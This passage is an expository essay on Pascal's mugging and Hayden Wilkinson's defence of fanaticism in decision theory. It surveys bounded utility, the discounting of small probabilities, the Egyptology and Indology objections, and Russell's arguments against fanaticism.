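# Pascal's Mugging and Hayden Wilkinson's Defence of Fanaticism

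## The mugging, the definition of fanaticism, and what Wilkinson accepts

In decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, fanaticism is the claim that a tiny chance of a large enough good is always better than a modest good for certain. Few philosophers have defended this claim, and many think a theory of choice that implies it must be flawed. Hayden Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020), a working paper that the journal *Ethics* published in 2022, argues that every way of avoiding fanaticism is worse than accepting it.

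The best-known case against fanaticism is a story about a robbery. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and AI, named the problem "Pascal's mugging" in a blog post of 19 October 2007 (date from the Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Pascal's mugging*). In his version, a stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless the victim hands over five dollars. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later changed the threat to a promise.

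### Bostrom's dialogue

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) is a dialogue in a dark alley between a mugger and Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician. In Pascal's wager, the real Pascal argued that a chance of infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God a good bet.

The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he has to bargain. He offers to come back tomorrow with double the contents of the wallet, then with ten times the contents. Pascal refuses both offers, and puts the chance that the man would keep the second promise at perhaps 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal reasonably replies that the wallet holds 10 livres, and that the man is much less likely to return with 20,000 livres than with 100, since he probably does not own that much. The mugger gains nothing by promising more as long as Pascal's trust in him falls faster than the promised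 sum grows.

So the mugger makes a different kind of promise. He says he is an Operator of the Seventh Dimension, with magical powers to deliver any finite amount of money or happiness. Pascal gives this a probability of one in a quadrillion. The mugger then asks how likely it is that he has the powers and will also use them to keep any promise he makes tonight, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. He loses the argument with this answer, because he has now given a single probability that covers promises of every size.

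The 10 livres are worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger calls this amount 1 util. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would break even, since 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁶ = 1. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, so Pascal's expected gain is 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 utils, or 99 after subtracting the 1 util in the wallet. Pascal finally objects that he has been having doubts about the mathematics of infinity. The mugger assures him that his own powers are strictly finite, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

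### Expected value, bounded utility and totalism

In this literature, a lottery is any option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. Its expected value is the sum of the values of those outcomes, each multiplied by its probability: p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ. Expected value theory ranks one lottery above another if and only if its expected value is greater. So a prize a million times more valuable exactly makes up for a chance a million times smaller, however small the chance already is.

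One way to stop the mugger is to use a bounded utility function, in which extra value adds less and less to an outcome's utility, and utility never passes a fixed ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is a billion utils. Whatever the mugger promises, his offer then adds at most 10⁻¹⁶ × 10⁹ utils, or one ten-millionth of a util, so Pascal does better to keep his wallet. Bostrom's Pascal gives up this defence before the serious bargaining begins, by agreeing that his utility has no upper limit. He also agrees that 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000, and that he is not averse to risk and does not value later days less than earlier ones.

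A ceiling on value looks more reasonable when applied to one person's own good than to the good of others. A person might well think that a millionth year of happiness would add less to her life than the second did. It is harder to defend the view that a stranger's life adds less value because many other strangers already exist. Totalism, the view that an outcome is better the greater the sum of value in all the lives it contains, rules this out, because each further life of a given quality adds as much as the one before, without limit.

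Wilkinson assumes totalism, which together with expected value theory implies fanatical verdicts. He also points out that giving up totalism would do little to avoid these verdicts. Averageism, for instance, ranks outcomes by average wellbeing, and an outcome can have an arbitrarily high average if it includes one blissful life that lasts long enough.

### The definition

Wilkinson states fanaticism by comparing two lotteries:

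- **L_risky** has a chance ε of producing an outcome worth V, and produces an outcome worth 0 if that chance fails.
- **L_safe** is certain to produce an outcome worth v.

Fanaticism is the view that for any probability ε above zero, however tiny, and any finite value v, some finite V is large enough to make L_risky better than L_safe. Because the V required can depend on ε and v, a fanatic can turn down any number of particular long shots on the ground that the prize is too small for the odds.

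Expected value theory implies fanaticism and also specifies how large the prize must be. V must exceed v/ε, which for Pascal's wallet is 10 quadrillion happy days. Fanaticism requires only that some finite prize be large enough, so a risk-averse person could insist on a prize a trillion times larger than v/ε and still be a fanatic. Wilkinson can therefore defend fanaticism without first defending expected value theory.

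In another way, the definition is demanding. The zero in L_risky need not stand for an empty or worthless world, because the zero on a scale of value is a convention, like zero on the Celsius scale. Every outcome of both lotteries might contain billions of happy lives, or a great deal of suffering, and the definition would still apply if the differences in value between the outcomes were in the right proportion.

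### From the story to an argument

Bostrom draws no moral from his dialogue, which ends with the mugger's thanks. The argument that readers usually take from it is a *reductio ad absurdum*, a refutation by way of an absurd consequence:

1. If fanaticism is true, then for some finite promise it is better to pay the mugger than to keep the wallet.
2. It is absurd to think that paying is better, whatever he promises.
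3. So fanaticism is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The first premise applies the definition, with the wallet as L_safe and the mugger's offer as L_risky, only if two assumptions hold. The first is that the probability stays the same as the promise grows, which Pascal conceded when he gave one probability for all promises. The second is that refusing is a safe option, with no vast prizes of its own.

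Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, deny the second of these assumptions. Their "many muggers" reply follows an old objection to Pascal's wager, that many possible gods might reward many different beliefs. The mugger's prize stands out only because he mentions it. If Pascal walks away, there may be equally tiny chances of equally vast rewards that nobody has mentioned, and where the two sides match, he can ignore the offer. A fanatic could welcome this reply, since it lets Pascal keep his wallet without rejecting fanaticism. But the match has to be very close, because any remaining difference in probability is multiplied by an enormous number, and the original problem returns.

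### What Wilkinson accepts

Wilkinson mentions the mugging once, in passing. He lists the dialogue among the reasons philosophers have given for rejecting fanaticism, and calls it a "compelling reductio ad absurdum" for fanatical verdicts about prudence, that is, about a person's own interests. He does not say that Pascal should pay. His subject is moral choice, and he builds the article around a different case.

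In Dyson's Wager, you have $2,000 to give to one of two charities. The first distributes bednets and will certainly prevent one more death from malaria with your money. (The certainty is a simplification. Wilkinson cites the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate of $3,710 per child's death prevented.) The second does speculative research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be everywhere in the far future of the universe. The physicist Freeman Dyson argued in 1979 that a computation could run forever on finite energy if it hibernated from time to time and the universe had the right structure. The universe probably lacks that structure, but if it has it, your donation might let infinitely many blissful minds live forever.

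Wilkinson lets the research's chance of success fall to 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ (10¹⁰⁰ is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe). Expected value theory still favours the research, and would even if the $2,000 could save a billion people from malaria. "Surely not, says my own intuition", Wilkinson writes, but he concludes that the research is the better option, that we should accept fanaticism in general, and that once we do, "we might as well accept expected value theory too".

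The prize in Dyson's Wager is infinite, but the definition of fanaticism covers only finite prizes. Wilkinson connects the two with Stochastic Dominance, the principle that one lottery is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. If a finite V already makes the long shot better than saving one life, then replacing V with infinitely many blissful lives at the same probability makes the lottery better still.

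Wilkinson discussed the mugging itself on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, after another user asked how he would respond to it and to Pascal's wager. Posting as HaydenW, he replied that both stories traditionally concern payoffs to oneself, and that he finds it "at least a little plausible" that individuals should in effect have bounded utility functions where only their own good is at stake. So he can say that Bostrom's Pascal should keep his money. For moral choices, he finds a bounded utility "not at all plausible", and he accepts the moral form of Pascal's wager, with some minor provisos.

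In the remaining case, the moral mugging, the stranger offers vast benefits to other people. Bostrom's mugger begins to make such an offer when he mentions the many orphans of the Seventh Dimension. Wilkinson grants that he gives such claims a probability above zero, and would therefore face these cases if anybody wanted to exploit him. He suspects that he could still refuse. A mugging, unlike Dyson's Wager, involves a second agent who is acting strategically, and a rule for maximising expected value that treated such situations in more detail might not require him to pay. He calls this speculation and says that he has no concrete proposal.

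Wilkinson shows that the risk of inviting more muggings does not justify refusing to pay, even if it raises the true price far above $5. Let the loss of $5 count as −5, and the loss of every dollar you will ever earn as −5,000,000. Let p be the probability that the mugger can and will do as he says. If he promises more than 5,000,000/p, you should pay according to expected value theory, even if it takes a lifetime's income. The same is true on any other fanatical theory once the promise is big enough. With Pascal's figure for p, the threshold for expected value theory is 5 × 10²² units. The ordinary losses from being a soft target will never outweigh a large enough promise. A strategic rule might instead judge whole policies for dealing with muggers, but its defenders would then need to explain why a policy with a tiny chance of an immense good should lose to a cheap and safe one. Until somebody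 writes down such a rule, fanaticism seems to let us refuse the moral mugger only until he promises enough.

Wilkinson also removes some of the strangeness by pointing out that fanaticism is a claim about how to rank lotteries once the probabilities are in place, not about how to arrive at them. A careful person would first look into all the ways paying might backfire, including any large harms. He admits that whether people would do this properly is "an enormous 'if'".

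### How much the intuition proves

The second premise of the reductio is persuasive because Pascal looks foolish, partly for reasons that have little to do with small probabilities. The mugger has just admitted that he meant to rob Pascal at gunpoint, and most of us have learned not to reward such people, whatever the expected value. Pascal is also gambling for his own happiness, where an upper limit on utility is fairly reasonable.

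Other cases remove these factors. Kosonen (2025), in *Introduction to Expected Value Fanaticism*, describes a series of offers of happy life in which the odds are known and no robber has to be trusted. Each new offer multiplies the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999, with immediate death if the chance fails. Every trade looks good. But after some 50,000 trades, the reader has a chance of less than one in 10²¹ of living 10^50,000 years and can expect to die shortly, having passed up a better than 99 per cent chance of ten billion years. Dyson's Wager also removes self-interest, and Wilkinson still feels drawn to the safe option. So there is a resistance to fanaticism itself, which the mugging mixes with other reasons to refuse.

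Wilkinson answers that intuitions about small probabilities deserve little weight. People reason badly about probability in general, he notes, as when gamblers believe that a run of losses makes a win due. They do no better with small probabilities. In one experiment, many respondents thought an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. Subjects in another would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. Jurors, he reports, are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000. If people wrongly treat a 1 per cent chance as no chance, they may be making the same mistake when they feel that Dyson's research is worthless.

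The juror study supports Wilkinson's main point, that people are nearly insensitive to differences among small probabilities, but it shows some sensitivity where his summary suggests none. In *Comparing Categorical and Probabilistic Fingerprint Evidence*, Garrett, Mitchell and Scurich (2018) gave a nationally representative sample of jury-eligible American adults a hypothetical robbery case. An examiner either stated that the defendant's prints matched or gave a probability of a match. Participants then rated how likely it was that the defendant had left the prints and committed the crime. They gave lower ratings for the weaker probabilistic evidence, but otherwise did not distinguish between the different match probabilities.

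People in these experiments wrongly ignored chances of about 1 in 100, but this does not show that it is wrong to ignore a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, where nobody can independently check the right answer. At most, the experiments weaken the intuitive evidence against fanaticism. They may also weaken the evidence for it, because one of Wilkinson's own arguments relies on the intuition that a big enough prize can always make up for a slight loss of probability, even when the probability is already minute.

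The philosopher Jacob Barrett argues against fanaticism in *In Defence of Moderation* (2024), where "moderation" means the rejection of fanaticism. He concedes that first impressions about small probabilities are suspect, but says the case against fanaticism gets stronger the longer one thinks about it, and he gives two reasons.

The first is the St. Petersburg lottery. Someone flips a coin until it lands heads. Heads on the first flip produces 2 happy lives, on the second 4, on the third 8, and the number keeps doubling. The chance of stopping at flip n is 1/2ⁿ and the prize is 2ⁿ lives, so each possible stopping point adds 1 to the expected value, making it infinite. The lottery therefore comes out better than saving any finite number of lives for certain. But every possible outcome is a finite number of lives, so the lottery is better than any outcome it could have. Barrett calls this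 "downright paradoxical" and blames fanaticism, which implies, given some widely accepted further assumptions, that such lotteries exist.

His second reason is practical. Under the same assumptions, fanaticism implies that any probability of infinite value is better than a guaranteed finite good of any size. Nobody can be certain that infinite value is impossible or out of reach, so a fanatic who wants to promote value would have to spend all her efforts on tiny differences in its probability. Barrett thinks it "suspiciously convenient" to suppose that these differences always cancel out.

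The first reason is the stronger objection to Wilkinson. It concerns the structure of the ranking, so doubts about how jurors handle a 1 per cent error rate have no bearing on whether a lottery can be better than every one of its own results. The second reason mostly restates what Wilkinson has already accepted. Dyson's Wager is a choice between a finite good and a minute chance of an infinite one. Wilkinson knowingly takes the chance, and calling the result absurd appeals again to the intuition in dispute. Even so, Barrett can fairly place the burden of proof on defenders of fanaticism. He says it would take "extremely strong arguments" to make him a fanatic, and Wilkinson offers four arguments, none of which starts from expected value theory.

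## Ways to refuse the mugger and what Wilkinson says they cost

Pascal has two main ways to refuse the mugger on principle. He can treat very small chances as zero, or he can cap how much any prize counts. Wilkinson's four arguments do not apply equally to both, and a person who avoids one argument usually faces another.

### Ignoring small probabilities

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, the philosopher Bradley Monton (2019) recommends discounting small probabilities, which means treating outcomes less likely than some threshold as if they had no chance of happening, however good or bad they would be. He concludes from Pascal's mugging and the St. Petersburg lottery that maximising expected utility will sometimes make people very likely to end up, needlessly, "poor and on death's door".

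The idea of ignoring very small probabilities is three centuries old. Nicolaus Bernoulli, the Swiss mathematician who devised the St. Petersburg lottery in 1713, suggested it, and later writers proposed specific thresholds. Kosonen (2022) recounts in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that the French naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, because that was a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day and reasonable people usually ignore it. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 on similar grounds. Monton's threshold is far lower, at 1 in 2 quadrillion, and he thinks people may set their own within reason.

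Under Monton's threshold, Bostrom's Pascal keeps his wallet, because he put the chance that the mugger would deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion, a fifth of the threshold. Had he put it at 1 in a quadrillion, the chance would have counted in full, and the mugger could have won by naming a big enough prize. Kosonen argues more generally that no threshold rules out all the objectionable choices and only those, because a chance just above the threshold can still outweigh any sure good if the prize is big enough. She allows that a vague threshold might reduce the problem.

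Why have a threshold at all? Wilkinson discusses an argument from the philosopher Nicholas Smith. Everyone agrees that we may ignore outcomes with a probability of exactly zero. But people have limited time and cannot work out exact probabilities, so any rule for them must allow a margin of error, and we may therefore also ignore probabilities up to some small ε. Wilkinson replies that this new rule needs a margin of error too, which takes us to 2ε, then 3ε, and in the end to ignoring everything. (Smith himself seems to favour a threshold that varies from lottery to lottery, which is compatible with fanaticism.)

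### Monton's argument that we live only once

A common defence of expected value theory is that if you take the same gamble often enough, your average winnings will almost certainly come close to its expected value. Monton objects that each person has only one short life. Even if Pascal could take a gamble with the mugger's odds once a second for eighty years, his chance of ever winning would be only about 1 in 4 million.

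Wilkinson finds this plausible where only the gambler's own life is at stake. He finds it less plausible for moral choices, because a great many people's choices affect how well the world goes. If they all maximise expected value, he argues, even fanatical gambles will eventually succeed. He admits that this argument is not decisive, since a person might reasonably care about how much good she herself does rather than whether she follows a sensible policy for the whole group.

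His reply also works only if the group is very large. Ten billion people gambling once a second for eighty years would win about 2,500 times at the mugger's odds, but at the odds in Dyson's Wager, 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, they would almost certainly never win. Wilkinson suggests in a footnote that the world plausibly contains infinitely many decision-makers. Even then, the gambles have to be independent, and if the universe lacks the structure that Dyson's scheme requires, every donation to the research fails, however many people give.

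### Putting a ceiling on value

Many economists prefer bounded utility, and Kosonen points out that the standard axioms of expected utility theory imply it. A simple example is the utility function x/(1 + x), where x is the value of an outcome. An outcome worth 1 has a utility of 0.5, one worth 9 has a utility of 0.9, and none reaches 1.

A ceiling on utility stops the mugger, but it also affects choices where success is likely. If x counts lives saved, saving 999 people for certain has a utility of 0.999, so it is better than a 99.8 per cent chance of saving any number of people, however large. A more realistic ceiling would be much higher, but the same would happen with larger numbers.

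### The continuum argument

Wilkinson takes his first argument from Nicholas Beckstead. It starts with one life saved for certain, which is traded for a 0.999999 chance of saving 10¹⁰ lives. The next trade multiplies the probability by 0.999999 again and raises the prize to 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ lives, and the series continues in this way. As with the offers of ever longer happy life, each trade looks good, but after about 37 million of them the chance of saving anybody is only 1 in 10 quadrillion. If every lottery in the series is better than the one before, and betterness is transitive (meaning that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C), then the last lottery is better than the first. Since the series can go on indefinitely, fanaticism follows.

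Both ways of refusing the mugger break this chain, but at different points. A person with Monton's threshold accepts some 35 million trades and then refuses the next, however large the prize, even though it reduces her chances by no larger a proportion than the others did. With the utility function x/(1 + x), even the second trade is a mistake. The first prize's utility is within a ten-billionth of the ceiling, so no further gain can make up for losing a millionth of the probability, and a higher ceiling would only move the refusal to a later trade.

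Wilkinson does not rely much on this argument. Its main premise, which he calls Minimal Trade-Offs, is that some such trade is always worth making. He sees "no obvious problems" with denying this premise other than the clash with intuition. Someone who finds fanaticism harder to believe than the denial can therefore reject the premise. In his other arguments, Wilkinson tries to show that rejecting it leads to further problems.

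### Scale dependence or extreme sensitivity

If you reject fanaticism, you hold that for some probability ε and some good v, no prize at probability ε is better than v for certain. You then have to say whether a big enough prize at probability ε could be better than the certainty of some good smaller than v. Wilkinson argues that either answer creates problems for your view.

If you answer yes, we can multiply every value in that comparison until the smaller good is worth v. The probabilities and the proportions between the values stay the same, but the long shot is no longer better. This violates Scale Independence, the principle that multiplying all the values in two lotteries by the same positive number does not change which is better.

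Bounded utility violates Scale Independence even in ordinary gambles. With the utility function x/(1 + x), compare a sure 0.1 with a 0.6 chance of 0.3:

- The sure thing has a utility of 0.1/1.1 = 0.091, and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0.3/1.3 = 0.138, so the gamble is better.
- With both values multiplied by ten, a sure 1 has a utility of 0.5, and a 0.6 chance of 3 has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, so the sure thing is better.

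Wilkinson thinks such a reversal makes sense for dollars or apples, since your hundredth apple is worth less to you than your first. He calls it incoherent for moral value, because one more unit of value is by definition an improvement of one unit. But the utility in these calculations need not measure value. You could agree that every life adds as much value as the last and still be more cautious when more is at stake, and the definition of a unit does not show that this caution is irrational.

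His other reason is that totalism has no natural unit of value. The same good could count as 1 or as 10, so a ranking that depends on the size of the stakes must use facts about value that totalism leaves out. A defender of bounded utility might answer that one human life is a natural enough unit. Wilkinson considers a version of totalism with a built-in unit, but objects that it is more complicated and that he finds no compelling independent reason to adopt it.

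Discounting small probabilities avoids scale dependence, because multiplying the values doesn't change the probabilities. Someone who discounts answers no to Wilkinson's question, since they hold that no prize at probability ε is better than even the tiniest sure good. But somewhere between ε and 1 there must be two probabilities, as close together as you like, such that no prize at the lower one is better than even the tiniest good at the higher one. Otherwise you could go from 1 down to ε in small steps, as in the continuum argument.

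Monton treats probabilities below 1 in 2 quadrillion as zero. A chance just above that threshold of ending one person's headache a second sooner therefore takes priority over a chance just below it of saving 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ lives. If the chance of saving those lives starts just above the threshold, shrinking the prize to almost nothing makes the gamble no worse than lowering its probability by an imperceptible amount.

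Wilkinson adds that nobody can estimate probabilities this precisely, so the theory will often be of little use near the threshold. Fanatics have a similar difficulty, because it can matter enormously to them whether a chance is zero or tiny. He answers that the difference between zero and a positive probability is one of kind, while crossing a threshold is only a difference in degree. This helps to explain why zero might be special in theory, but in practice a person who doubts the mugger may find it just as hard to tell a chance of zero from one of 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

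### The Egyptology objection

The third argument adapts an objection to averageism that the philosopher Jeff McMahan was the first to publish, in 1981. If averageism is true, whether you should have a child can depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt, because the new life might raise or lower the average over all of history. Totalism avoids this result, but Wilkinson argues that totalists who reject fanaticism face the same problem when they choose between lotteries.

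Bounded utility violates Background Independence, the principle that adding the same unaffected value to every outcome of two lotteries does not change which is better. In the earlier choice between a sure 1 and a 0.6 chance of 3, the sure thing was better by 0.5 to 0.45. Now suppose that the lives of the ancient Egyptians were worth 9 in total. The sure thing brings the total to 10, with a utility of 10/11 = 0.909. The gamble brings it to 12 or leaves it at 9, for an expected utility of 0.6 × 12/13 + 0.4 × 9/10 = 0.914. The gamble is now better, although your choice doesn't affect the ancient Egyptians. Harris, in *Summary*, a short account of Wilkinson's article, attributes the problem to the upper bound on utility, because what you should do depends on how close the world already is to that bound.

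Discounting small probabilities does not have this problem, since a fixed addition changes no probabilities. Wilkinson therefore replaces the fixed past with an uncertain one and applies Stochastic Dominance, which compares lotteries by their chances of reaching each level of value. For example, a lottery with a one-third chance of 2 and a one-third chance of 1 dominates a lottery with a one-half chance of 1, because it is more likely to yield at least 1 (2/3 against 1/2) and only it can yield 2. The principle alone does not rank a long shot against a sure good, because the sure good is more likely to reach a modest level of value and the long shot is more likely to reach a high one.

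Uncertainty about the past can change this. Let the safe option be worth 1 for certain, and let the risky option be a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million. (Most opponents of fanaticism would accept this gamble, but the same reasoning applies at much longer odds.) Suppose your uncertainty about the value of the past follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very fat tails, centred on 0 and with a scale of 1,000. This means that half the probability lies between −1,000 and 1,000. Adding the past to each option gives these chances of reaching three different totals:

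| Total value | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| At least −1,000 | 0.75016 | 0.75025 |
| At least 0 | 0.50032 | 0.50050 |
| At least 1,000 | 0.25016 | 0.25075 |

The risky option is ahead at every other total too. To see why, consider a total of at least 0. The sure 1 makes the difference only if the past falls short of 0 by no more than 1, which has a probability of about 0.0003. The risky prize makes the difference if the past falls short by almost any amount and the gamble also succeeds, which has a probability of about 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005. So anyone who accepts Stochastic Dominance must rank the risky option higher here, even if she thinks it no better when the past is fixed. (One sentence in Wilkinson's article names the safe option as the dominant one, but his argument requires the risky one.)

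The argument depends on a special kind of uncertainty. Wilkinson's result holds for Cauchy distributions with a scale of at least v/ε, so with one life at stake and a chance of 1 in 10 quadrillion, the scale must be at least 10 quadrillion lives. An ordinary bell curve does not work because its tails are too thin. Any distribution with a worst case also fails, because the safe option is certain to be at least one life above the worst case and the risky option is not.

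Wilkinson concedes that we may know enough about Egypt to rule out such a distribution, but the past is only part of the background. He cites the philosopher Christian Tarsney's argument that our uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets has the right shape for chances down to one in a billion, and probably much lower. If Tarsney is right, rejecting fanaticism would spare us few fanatical choices in practice.

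Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* gives a version that does not need fat tails. With illustrative numbers, suppose a distant planet has a 10 per cent chance of containing no happy lives, and a 9 per cent chance each of containing one, two, three and so on up to ten. You can add one happy life for certain, or take a gamble that adds eleven if the planet contains none and nothing otherwise. The two options have the same chances for almost every total, except that the gamble moves 1 per cent of the probability from a total of one life to a total of eleven. The gamble therefore dominates, but only because its success depends on what the planet contains. In Wilkinson's version, the gamble and the past are independent.

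Discounters could avoid the objection by giving up Stochastic Dominance, which the simplest kind of discounting already violates. It ranks a free ticket with a tiny chance of winning a prize no higher than having no ticket. Kosonen notes that using the ignored outcomes to break ties solves this case but not some more complicated ones. She also describes tail discounting, which ignores only the very best and very worst outcomes. It avoids these violations but leaves people open to money pumps, series of trades in which they end up paying for something they could have kept for free.

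### The Indology objection

The fourth argument uses the same lotteries but supposes that you could learn the truth about the past. Wilkinson moves the uncertainty to the Indus Valley civilisation (3300 to 1300 BCE), about which archaeologists still have much to discover. He imagines that many years of research would reveal exactly how much value it contained.

If you reject fanaticism and accept Background Independence, you already know how you would choose after the research. For example, you might refuse a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million in favour of a sure 1. If the past turned out to be worth −4,000, you would be choosing between a sure total of −3,999 and a gamble with a 1 in 1,000 chance of 996,000 and otherwise −4,000. You would judge the gamble no better, and you would do the same whatever the past was worth. Yet before the research, Stochastic Dominance requires you to judge the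 gamble better, so you may not act on the judgement you know the research would lead you to.

This violates Negative Reflection, the principle that if one lottery would not be better than another once you learned the answer to a question, whatever that answer was, then it is not better now. Kosonen illustrates the principle with a traveller who expects either heavy rain or burning sunshine. She will be glad of her umbrella if it rains and will not mind having it if the sun shines, so it would be odd for her to prefer leaving it at home.

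Bounded utility does not violate Negative Reflection, because a lottery's expected utility is an average of the expected utilities it would have after each possible discovery. If one option would have higher expected utility than another whatever the archaeologists found, it already does. Defenders of bounded utility face the simpler Egyptology objection instead. The Indology objection applies to people who discount small probabilities but want to keep both Background Independence and Stochastic Dominance.

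Wilkinson thinks this result is far more absurd than fanaticism. It is also harder to blame on poor intuitions about small numbers, because the objection to it is that a person must act against a conclusion she knows she would reach. Still, Kosonen points out that two of the principles behind the result, Stochastic Dominance and Negative Reflection, also imply that fanaticism is false.

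## Russell's objection and Wilkinson's reply

Russell (2023) proved in *On two arguments for fanaticism* that anyone who accepts both Stochastic Dominance and Negative Reflection must reject fanaticism. Wilkinson's Indology argument uses the same two principles to support fanaticism. Its premises therefore contradict one another, and the argument fails.

### A lottery better than all its own outcomes

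Under Negative Reflection, if one lottery would not be better than another after you learned the answer to some question, no matter what the answer was, then it is not better now.

Let X be the St. Petersburg lottery, which yields 2, 4, 8 and so on happy lives with chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Expected value theory ranks X above every outcome it could have. Let Y be a similar lottery that depends on a separate coin and yields one more life in each case (3, 5, 9 and so on). By Stochastic Dominance, Y is better than X.

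Now suppose that somebody flips Y's coin first and tells you the result. If Y has yielded 9 lives, X is better, because X is a St. Petersburg lottery that is still to be played. The same holds for any other number of lives Y could have yielded. So Y is better than X now, but it will be worse once you know its result.

A risk-averse fanatic might not rank this lottery above all its outcomes, but Russell shows how to build another that she must rank that way. He sets the first prize at zero and makes each later prize so large that the lottery's small chance of it is better than getting the previous prize for certain. Fanaticism guarantees that such prizes exist.

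The conflict implies that a fanatic would sometimes do better to ignore free information. Suppose you can wait for Y's result and then take X if X turns out to be at least as good. X will be at least as good whatever Y's result is, so this plan amounts to taking X, which is worse than taking Y straight away. Russell finds this hard to accept, because a judgement based on more information should be at least as good a guide as one based on less.

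### What is left of Wilkinson's case

Wilkinson's other arguments do not use Negative Reflection, so the proof does not affect them. But he found the Indology argument the most compelling. According to that argument, people who discount small probabilities must sometimes act against a conclusion they know they would reach. The same objection applies to fanatics who accept Stochastic Dominance, but not to defenders of bounded utility.

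A fanatic might reply that Negative Reflection is reliable only for questions with finitely many answers, and that Y could pay infinitely many different amounts. Russell considers a weaker principle of this kind, the Sure Thing Principle. Suppose two lotteries are equally good if some event does not happen. Then, according to this principle, one is at least as good as the other overall exactly when it is at least as good if the event does happen. Fanatics can accept this principle, but it cannot support the Indology argument, because the uncertainty about the Indus Valley also ranges over infinitely many values.

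Russell does find a new argument for fanaticism that uses the weaker principle. On one bounded utility function, n happy lives have a utility of −2⁻ⁿ. No lives have a utility of −1, one life −0.5 and two lives −0.25, and the upper bound is 0. One life for certain is better than a coin flip between none and two, because its expected utility is −0.5 and the coin flip's is −0.625. This function also satisfies Background Independence, because adding a fixed number of lives to every outcome multiplies all the expected utilities by the same amount.

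The trouble comes from bad outcomes, because Background Independence requires the same caution below zero as above it, so the curve has to keep getting steeper as things get worse. If −n stands for n miserable lives, ten such lives have a utility of −1,024, and twenty have a utility of about −1.05 million. A 1 in 1,000 chance of twenty miserable lives is therefore worse than ten for certain, and even at longer odds the gamble is worse if it involves enough lives. This is negative fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough loss is always worse than a modest loss for certain.

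Russell proves that the Sure Thing Principle and Background Independence, with some further assumptions, imply either fanaticism or negative fanaticism. One assumption, which he calls Compensation, is that a big enough change in one part of the world can always offset a change for the better or worse elsewhere. Another is that a coin flip between a good outcome and a bad one is itself good, bad or neutral.

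### Russell's options

Russell does not conclude that fanaticism is false. "I don't know", he writes, and he thinks that every consistent view is strange. He takes Stochastic Dominance for granted and lists four options:

- **Keep Negative Reflection, or a similar principle, and reject fanaticism.** You must then give up either Background Independence or Compensation. Without Background Independence, settled facts about distant places can change what you should do here. Without Compensation, a galaxy can run out of room for more value.
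- **Reject such principles but keep the Sure Thing Principle.** This looks arbitrary, because much the same reasons support both. You must also accept some form of fanaticism or give up one of the assumptions that lead to it.
- **Reject the Sure Thing Principle as well.** People who discount small probabilities do this. They allow free information to make things worse even in simple cases, and the question of fanaticism stays open.
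- **Deny that all lotteries can be compared.** A long shot might then be neither better nor worse than a safe option, nor exactly as good.

Wilkinson tried to place the burden of proof on his opponents by arguing that anyone who keeps a set of simple principles must accept fanaticism. The list changes that burden, because Russell shows that only people who reject fanaticism can keep some of the simplest principles.

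### The coin example

Russell also objects to an argument for fanaticism by Nicholas Beckstead and the philosopher Teruji Thomas. The argument relies on Separability, the principle that adding the same unaffected part of the world to two lotteries does not change which is better, even if that part is uncertain.

A 99 per cent chance of a million happy lives is obviously better than a 1 per cent chance of one happy life. Suppose that a distant planet will contain one happy life in exactly the cases where the first lottery produces its million, and that the second lottery produces its one life in the remaining cases. With the planet included, the first lottery gives a 99 per cent chance of 1,000,001 lives and the second gives one life for certain. By Separability, the first is still better, so it is worth giving up 1 per cent of the probability for a large enough prize. Repeated trades of this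 kind lead to fanaticism, as in the continuum argument.

But Separability conflicts with Stochastic Dominance. Russell proved this by adapting earlier results, and Wilkinson later gave a simpler example that uses a fair coin. Lottery H gives a St. Petersburg lottery if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and lottery T does the reverse. H and T have the same chances of the same outcomes, so they are equally good.

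Suppose that a distant galaxy will receive H whatever you do, and that the same coin flips decide what happens in both places. If you choose H, heads doubles every prize and tails brings nothing anywhere. If you choose T, exactly one of the two places receives the prize. The chances of each total are:

| Total happy lives | You choose H | You choose T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
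| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

The rows continue in the same way, with equal chances in both columns. T plus H is better than H plus H by Stochastic Dominance, because it replaces a one-half chance of nothing with a one-half chance of two lives. But Separability implies that they are equally good, because T and H are equally good.

The example depends on an endless list of prizes. If heads paid a single life instead, H plus H would be a coin flip between two lives and none, T plus H would be one life for certain, and Stochastic Dominance would not rank either above the other.

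The example does not assume fanaticism. Anyone who thinks that only the number of happy lives matters has to give up Separability or Stochastic Dominance. Russell thinks Stochastic Dominance is much harder to give up. He adds that once we know Separability has exceptions, we should put less trust in our intuitions about particular cases of it.

### Wilkinson's restricted principle

In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson accepts that Separability is false and looks for a weaker version that still supports fanaticism. Russell had suggested restricting Separability to lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes. Wilkinson rejects this restriction because our choices could still depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played the St. Petersburg lottery.

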